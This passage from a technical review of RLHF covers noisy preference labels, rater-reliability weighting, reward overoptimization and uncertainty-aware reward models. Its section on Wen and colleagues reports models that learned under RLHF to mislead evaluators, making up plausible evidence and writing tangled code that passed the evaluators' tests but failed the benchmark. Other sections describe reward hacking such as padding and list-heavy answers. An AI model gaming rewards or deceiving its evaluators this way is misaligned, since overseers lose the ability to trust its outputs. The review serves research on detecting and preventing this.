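$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The product runs over the raters who judged pair $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave, and $\pi_t$ is the overall frequency of preference $t$. The second step takes these probabilities as given and updates each rater's matrix by counting how often the rater gave each label, weighting every pair by the probability of each true preference. It also updates the overall frequencies. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle. Each round fits the recorded votes at least as well as the last, although the procedure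 can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Weighting votes by rater accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 90 percent of the time choose A, and three who are right 60 percent of the time choose B. If we ignore ties and start with equal odds, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 9, and each vote for B multiplies them by two-thirds. The final odds are 24 to 1 in favour of A.

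The most probable label then becomes the training label, and RGPO drops pairs for which this label is a tie. The average of the three diagonal entries in a rater's matrix is that rater's reliability score. To set the weight of a pair, RGPO leaves out tie votes and finds the reliability-weighted share $P$ of votes for one answer. It converts this share into a measure of agreement and then into a weight:

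$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \tilde s = \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}+1\Big)$$

The agreement $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. The weight $\tilde s$ multiplies the pair's DPO loss. With equally reliable raters and $\lambda = 1$, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 vote 0.88. The adjustment is mild because the weight is never less than 0.5, so a contested pair still affects training more than half as much as a unanimous one.

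Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, with votes from 227 people, and on the HelpSteer2 data that retain disagreements. They compared it with ordinary training, which counts every vote equally, using DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference model). They started from two finished assistants, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measured how often a language model judged the resulting assistant's answers better than those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates for DPO, with AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

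| Data and model | Benchmark | Before further training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
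| HelpSteer2, Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Across all methods and measures, including AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction, RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates and lowered four, by at most 1.1 points. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant. Ten of those were with SimPO, which also showed the largest effects, so some training methods evidently suffer much more than others when raters disagree. On HelpSteer2, SimPO cut the Llama model's uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6 to 12.3 percent, and RGPO brought it back to 25.6 percent. On MultiPref, RGPO raised the same win rate for Qwen with SimPO from 69.1 to 85.4 percent.

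The HelpSteer2 rows support the critics in one respect, since training with DPO on equally weighted votes lowered the Llama model's scores on both benchmarks. But the comparison doesn't show that disagreement was the cause, because other features of the dataset could also have lowered the scores of an already well-trained assistant. RGPO recovered only part of Qwen's loss on AlpacaEval 2.

The researchers also tested the parts of RGPO separately, on MultiPref with the Llama model. Weighting pairs by agreement, the most direct remedy for the complaint about 3–2 and 5–0 votes, did little by itself. Without estimates of raters' reliability, it left the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 almost unchanged, at 35.8 percent against 35.6 for plain DPO, and lowered the Arena-Hard result from 43.7 to 42.5 percent. Estimating the hidden labels without the weights raised the two results to 37.5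 and 45.4 percent, which is most of RGPO's improvement over plain DPO.

Much of RGPO's benefit may come from dropping contested pairs. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12 to 29 percent in MultiPref and from 12 to 32 percent in HelpSteer2. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence and trained with ordinary DPO. This produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2. The test is incomplete because a rater can be confident about a pair even when other raters disagree.

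The gains on HelpSteer2 are also poor evidence that RGPO works by finding trustworthy raters, because the dataset doesn't identify who gave each score. The researchers instead treated each score's position in the record as a separate rater. They found systematic differences between positions, so position may carry some information about who was rating.

### One true preference or a spread of preferences

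The main objection to RGPO is that it assumes a single true preference. It estimates a rater's reliability from how well that person's votes agree with everyone else's. Suppose 70 percent of raters like detailed answers, 30 percent like short ones, and all of them read carefully. The inferred preference will tend to match the larger group's, and members of the smaller group will look unreliable. If a rater matches the inferred preference only 30 percent of the time, RGPO's first step counts that rater's vote for B as evidence for A. Few raters in MultiPref scored that low, and Huang and colleagues attribute the very low scores mainly to raters having judged very few pairs.

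The hidden preference is meant to be a statistical summary of diverse judgements, not to impose one correct answer, but the training label still comes from that summary. The benchmarks can't show whether this imposes one answer in practice, because they use a single language-model judge whose scores reflect one set of tastes. An assistant could score higher on them while serving people with other tastes less well.

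Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to predict the spread of preferences instead. In their model an answer's value varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance that the first of two answers wins is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

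where $\Phi$ converts a value into the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. An answer that some people love and others hate can then have the same mean as one that everybody finds acceptable, but a larger $s$.

Comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation of each answer's score. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor doesn't change any prediction, and neither does adding a constant to all the means. For example, if two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the first wins 76 percent of the time. The result is the same with means of 0.2 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1. In a model trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons, the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information.

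Their solution is to add two coarse labels for individual answers, called anchors. One records whether the answer's value exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$, the other whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$. If a share $q_1$ of judgements clears the low threshold and a share $q_2$ clears the high one, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

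Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84 percent of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50 percent put it above 2, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2. If 98 percent put another answer above 0 and 50 percent put it above 2, its mean is also 2 but its standard deviation is only about 1. A single threshold would give only one equation, which isn't enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation.

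Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair. Among the 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model had an accuracy on RewardBench of 71.7 percent when trained on vote shares and 75.9 percent when trained on majority labels. The model with a mean and spread reached 73.2 percent without anchors and 78.4 to 82.1 percent in its three versions with anchors. The anchored versions' advantage was less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one of them scored 58.2 percent, below the 59.3 percent of the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares.

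In these comparisons, discarding vote shares had a mixed effect on accuracy. Reward models trained on majority labels scored higher on RewardBench when the training data was MultiPref and lower when it was HelpSteer3, another Nvidia dataset. The difference was clearer when the researchers used the reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter assistant with PPO and scored its answers with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. Scores soon fell for assistants trained with the majority-label model or the unanchored mean-and-spread model, which the researchers attribute to reward overoptimization, but remained stable for those trained with the anchored versions. Selecting answers by a low estimate of their value, which penalizes a wide spread, also gave better results than selecting by the mean.

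It is less clear that the anchored models succeed because they represent human disagreement. The anchors came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 language models, not from people. The researchers turned these models' scores into labels using two thresholds. A single score per answer provides a capable model's estimate of the answer's quality, which none of the competing models had, but no direct information about how people differ. Also, multiplying all means and standard deviations by one factor doesn't change which answer ranks first, even with a penalty for spread, so the ambiguity that the researchers prove can't by itself explain the gain. To separate these explanations, someone would need to give a Bradley–Terry model the same extra labels or collect the anchors from many people.

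### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In all these experiments on assistants, a model scored the answers, so the scores could be wrong in the same ways as the labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the output on tasks with known correct answers, so they could measure people's approval separately from correctness.

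The researchers used PPO, as in ordinary RLHF, to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for that problem (34 on average). Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had 10 minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

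The time limits applied only to these evaluators, not to the labels used in training. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on judgments of arguments that people made without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two assistants. For programming, a simple rule gave a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers designed this rule to imitate people, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

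| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training on the untimed judgements, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They took at least as much care as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

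Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed at least one of the evaluator's.

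A control experiment points to the reward as the cause. Training the models with actual correctness as the reward made them more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Because only the reward changed, this is stronger evidence for the causal claim than the persistence of false answers in deployed assistants.

In the experiment, the programming reward measured something easier to satisfy than correctness, and the model learned to exploit the difference. This supports a different criticism from the one about inconsistent raters. The reward involved no rater during training and always gave the same program the same score, so a method that estimates flip rates or reliability would have found nothing to correct.

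The size of the effect may not carry over to other assistants. The models were small by current standards, and they learned to persuade people on two tasks where answers are slow to check. Evaluators could give only a verdict and their confidence in it. Wen and colleagues note that more capable evaluators, or evaluators who give more detailed feedback, might be harder to mislead.

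## Experiments that give the reward model a measure of its own uncertainty

Even when labels are perfectly consistent, a reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are high only by mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how reliable each score is and to steer the assistant away from answers with doubtful scores. This works well when separately trained reward models make different errors, but poorly when they all make the same one. Two studies from 2026 compare or refine these estimates, but neither reports training an assistant with them.

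### How real quality rises and then falls

To observe reward overoptimization, researchers have to measure real quality throughout training, which would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. (This Gao is not the author of the label-noise experiments.)

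Their "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each pair of answers, the researchers always labeled the one with the higher gold score the winner, so the labels contained no noise. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized an assistant against a proxy and tracked the assistant's gold score, which the optimization did not use.

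They optimized either with PPO, as in ordinary RLHF, or with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is used. Best-of-$n$ changes the distribution of answers without changing the assistant's parameters. The resulting KL divergence from the original assistant is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

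With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Scores are relative to the starting model's average, so $R = 0$ means no improvement. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how much real quality the early steps gain, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Once the gold score falls below zero, the assistant is worse than before training, although its proxy score is its highest yet. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$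 formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors of equal size can't explain the fall, because with such errors the highest-scoring answer is still the best guess, as in the earlier example of 16 answers. Gao and colleagues similarly prove that if the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, they had seen optimized assistants write very long answers where a short one would have been better. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should flag such answers.

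Larger proxies reached higher gold scores before the decline, mainly because $b$ shrank steadily with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The assistant's size mattered less. An assistant with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This evidence is limited because the researchers tried only two sizes.

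The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out any gap between what labels reward and what people want.

Other studies have found the same basic pattern with different models and data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the curves with openly available models, although with best-of-$n$ the decline was hard to see until label noise was added. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found a decline with reward models trained on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied overoptimization in the family of methods that includes DPO.

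### Turning disagreement into an error bar

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same comparisons. The models differ only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of some parameters and the order of the training data. The models should agree on an answer's score if the comparisons determine it. Otherwise, each model extrapolates differently, and the spread of their scores serves as the error bar. This spread is meant to measure uncertainty in the reward model, whereas Fang and colleagues' work predicts the spread of human preferences.

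The assistant can then maximise a penalized score:

$$r_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - c\,s(x,y)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the models' scores for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ is their standard deviation, and the constant $c$ sets how cautious the training is. Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt, one in a familiar style and one in an unusual style.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized score, $c = 1$ |
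|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| Unusual | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 1.09 |

The unusual answer has the higher mean, but the penalty reverses the choice. Any value of $c$ below about 0.38 would leave the unusual answer ahead. The reversal may also be a mistake, because the unusual answer could deserve 4.5.

The penalty can't help if all five models are wrong in the same way. Suppose the unusual answer is bad but the models score it 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. The standard deviation is only 0.06, so the penalized score is 2.94 and the bad answer wins easily.

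The spread can also be misleading because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores. One model might score two answers 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 0. Both score the first answer one point higher, yet each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 2. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, so that all the models' scores have roughly the same origin.

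Dropout takes less compute because it needs only one trained model. The researcher switches off a random fraction of the model's internal units, has the model score the answer, and repeats this with other random selections. The spread of the scores again serves as the error bar.

Bayesian methods treat the model's weights as uncertain quantities. They start from a prior distribution over the weights and use the comparisons to narrow it. Because this is impractical for all the weights of a large network, researchers often fix the network and treat only its last layer this way. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. A Laplace approximation replaces the exact distribution of the weights with a normal one centred on the best fit. In a simplified version, the standard deviation of the score is

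$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top$$

The sum runs over the comparisons, $z_w$ and $z_l$ belong to the preferred and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets how narrow the prior is. The formula closely resembles the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' lower confidence bound. For example, suppose $\lambda = 1$ and careers and maritime insurance correspond to two separate features. If 99 comparisons involve answers that differ by one unit in the careers feature and none involves the insurance feature, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, for one unit of the careers feature and 1 for one unit of the insurance feature.

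This calculation measures coverage directly, but only in terms of the features the network already has. If the network represents a padded answer and a thorough one with nearly the same numbers, $u$ will be small for both.

### Two ensemble studies with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues report that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling, and also in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce overoptimization but leave much of it in place. Both studies trained five reward models per ensemble and found that an ensemble usually beats a single model, but they disagree mainly about how much overoptimization remains.

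Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design. Their assistant had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In one condition they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) from the mean.

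In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was about 30 percent higher with clean labels and 70 to 75 percent higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not. With PPO, those two rules reduced the decline in gold score but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

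Comparing the final answers helps separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of the penalty. The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above the answer from training or selection with a single reward model. In these comparisons, 25 percent of the labels were wrong.

| Size of each reward model | Optimization | Plain mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
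| 7 million | Best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-$n$ sampling, averaging alone produced most of the gain. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, although the PPO results varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model was the comparison. With noisy labels and the plain mean, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training, so the assistant was moving towards answers the models disagreed on. With the penalty, the variance grew by only about 20 percent, which is consistent with the penalty working as intended.

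Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's loss on held-out test pairs doesn't show whether it is safe to optimize. In one set of five, optimizing against the model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. A developer who trains a single reward model therefore can't rely on ordinary test results to tell whether it is robust.

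The sample answers show that the variance penalty can reduce repetition without fixing factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, an assistant trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The assistant trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied paragraph, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is much closer and lies to the south.

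Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on real human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For a third task, writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article, they used data on whether one text follows from another. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times. This let them compare ensembles built from one pretrained version with ensembles built from several.

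The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on the helpfulness data averaged 69.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. The human comparisons had left much of the reward function undetermined, and optimization exposed the resulting differences between models.

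Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. On the Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ selection beat the original assistant 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90 percent with an ensemble of separately pretrained members, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean score made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

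Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how the assistants' answers had changed. After training for helpfulness, the ensemble-trained assistant used a list format in about half its answers, compared with roughly 8 percent in the human comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original posts. After training for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error. In each case, the individual reward models tended to produce the same change as the ensemble, so their scores were little help in detecting it.

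These shared errors do not necessarily come from raters. Lists were about as common in the answers people preferred as in those they rejected, so the comparisons show no general preference for lists. Raters did slightly prefer longer summaries, however, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may make the same extrapolation error. They add that dropout may have the same weakness.

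The two conclusions are compatible because the experiments could detect different things. Coste and colleagues added noise by flipping labels at random, which doesn't favour any style of answer. Reward models trained from different seeds are more likely to make different errors in response to such noise than in response to a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. They also judged success only by the gold model that had supplied the labels. If that model overrated lists, producing more lists would have counted as progress. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the reward models' data. By PaLM 2's ratings, quality declined more during reinforcement learning than it did by the T5 judge's. The claim that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization is therefore well supported when a proxy is compared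 with the model it imitates, but much less so when it is compared with people.

### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

Many researchers have adopted one method of estimating uncertainty without testing others. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, applies the same tests to four methods. The first trains 20 small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model. The second trains eight low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the whole language model with much less computation than retraining it. The third applies dropout to a model trained with DPO, which scores an answer by the change in its probability. The fourth is the Bayesian last layer described above.

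Each method produces a score and an uncertainty $u$, and the researchers build an interval extending $c\,u$ on either side of the score. They call a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. With $c = 1$, the prediction for the two answers in the earlier table would not be confident, because the familiar answer's interval, 1.89 to 2.11, lies inside the unusual answer's, 1.09 to 3.91. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores within those intervals give a 26 to 88 percent chance that raters prefer the unusual answer.

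To include confidence, the researchers combine ordinary accuracy, $A$, with the share of pairs on which a model is confidently right, $CT$, and the share on which it is confidently wrong, $CF$. Their ranking score is

$$RS = \frac{CT}{A + 0.2\,(1-A)} - \frac{CF}{(1-A) + 0.2\,A}$$

For example, a model with 80 percent accuracy that is confidently right on 50 percent of pairs and confidently wrong on 5 percent scores 0.46. If it were confidently wrong on 10 percent, it would score 0.32. The researchers chose the weight of 0.2, and a different weight could change how the methods rank.

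The experiments measure calibration separately, in two ways. The first is the average gap between the predicted chance that an answer wins and how often it does win. The second is how far the actual win rate falls outside the predicted bounds. Very wide bounds would do well on the second measure but be useless in practice, so the ranking score also rewards confidence.

The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian last layer was best in most settings but did worse than the 20-head ensemble on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. Calibration was similar across methods, with an average gap usually below 10 percentage points.

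The language model's size and prior training mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty. The researchers started either from Qwen 3, a general-purpose family of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork versions of Qwen 3 that another group had trained as reward models. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better with the Skywork versions because they rely on the features the model already has. With plain Qwen 3, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust those features.

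Starting from the Skywork versions helps because they had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. The result suggests that developers should prioritize better data and features over a more elaborate uncertainty estimate.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. With increasing size, the share of confidently right predictions rose faster than the share of confidently wrong ones fell. The calibration error of the bounds also rose sharply for the 20-head ensemble built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

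*RewardUQ* evaluates reward models without training assistants on them, to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. But RewardBench consists of prepared pairs of answers, and the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found appeared only after an assistant had been optimized for high scores over many steps. A reward model that is well calibrated on prepared pairs can still be confidently wrong about the answers that an assistant learns to give during this optimization.

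### Calibrated intervals and reweighted updates

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose getting an interval from a single reward model and using it to adjust how much the assistant learns from each answer. Their method, UARM, learns from numerical scores for individual answers rather than from comparisons between answers. The reward model predicts a series of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the possible scores should fall. For the 90 percent quantile, for example, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high.

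A second step, conformal calibration, checks the quantiles against examples held out from training. Suppose the quantiles divide an answer's possible scores into 20 slots, each of which should contain the true score 5 percent of the time. For each held-out example, the researchers count how many neighbouring slots they need to include the true score, starting with the narrowest block. If the quantiles are accurate, 18 slots will be enough for about 90 percent of the examples. If the quantiles are too close together, 19 may be needed. The researchers then use the number that covers about 90 percent of the held-out examples for every new answer, so answers with wider slots get wider intervals.

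This procedure guarantees that the intervals contain the true score at least 90 percent of the time on average, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. But it assumes that new answers come from the same source as the held-out examples. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption by design, since it moves the assistant towards answers that were rare or absent before. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable. This matters because developers most need warnings about answers far from the training data.

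The second part of UARM changes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. In GRPO, the assistant writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the assistant writes four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 and mistakenly gives 20 to a padded one full of buzzwords. The mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66.

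UARM treats the width of each interval as a sign of noise. It converts the width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each answer and subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate how much the answers really differ, $\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2$. The new advantage for an answer with score $r_i$ is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 + \sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

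The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a doubtful one. In the example, the group's variance is about 44. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The average noise variance is then 25.75, which leaves about 18.25 of the group's variance for real differences. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, so the answer influences the assistant much less.

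However, the good answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still subtracts the plain mean, which includes the mistaken 20, and now divides by a smaller number. In this example, reweighting keeps the assistant from learning too much from the bad answer, but the assistant still learns to avoid the good one. Giving doubtful scores less weight in the mean would address this.

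The published gains concern the first part of the method. Pan and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the scores in three existing datasets: helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method that estimates uncertainty, they took the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in true scores the predictions explained. They tested a reward model without uncertainty estimates on random halves.

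| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 39.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 63.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 88.1% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

UARM came first on all three datasets, but its lead over the best competitor was only 1.6 to 3.0 points. Each method also selected its own half of the answers, and the share of variation explained depends partly on how varied that half is. Average squared error, which is less affected by this, fell from 0.042 to 0.013 on PKU-SafeRLHF but only from 0.396 to 0.387 on HelpSteer.

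Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the intervals help identify which predictions to trust on data similar to the training set. They report no results for an assistant trained with the reweighted updates and leave that evaluation to future work.

### Penalties compared with cheaper safeguards

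Uncertainty penalties are worth using only if they prevent harm that simpler measures don't. The obvious alternative is the KL penalty, which published pipelines already include and which needs no extra reward models. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the assistant moved from the starting model, but the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

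Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments provide the best evidence that an uncertainty penalty adds something to a KL penalty. With noisy labels and a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement. With an ensemble and a cautious rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and removed almost none of it. This is probably because a KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including good ones, while an uncertainty penalty mainly discourages departures that the reward models score differently. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles achieved better scores at the same distance from the starting model, and they regard the two safeguards as complementary.

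Larger reward models also help, and their benefits appear to add to those of ensembles. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles with the two cautious rules still beat single models when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the assistant. But a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between several reward models and one larger one. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning extra copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a bigger one. That argument is weaker when a bigger pretrained model is already available, because an ensemble of five still needs every copy to score every answer during training.

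The ensembles that take the least compute to train are also the least diverse, because their members share the same pretraining and many of its errors. Pretraining each member separately would be too expensive for most developers. A larger single reward model is not a dependable substitute for a diverse ensemble, since the benefit of size varies by task. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward model, which they used only as a judge, correctly predicted human choices between Reddit summaries 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for the next size down. On the helpfulness dialogues, which are closer to what an assistant does, the figures were 71.5 and 69.2 percent.

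Fresh comparisons, like those Meta collected in weekly batches, supply the evidence that the reward model lacks. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

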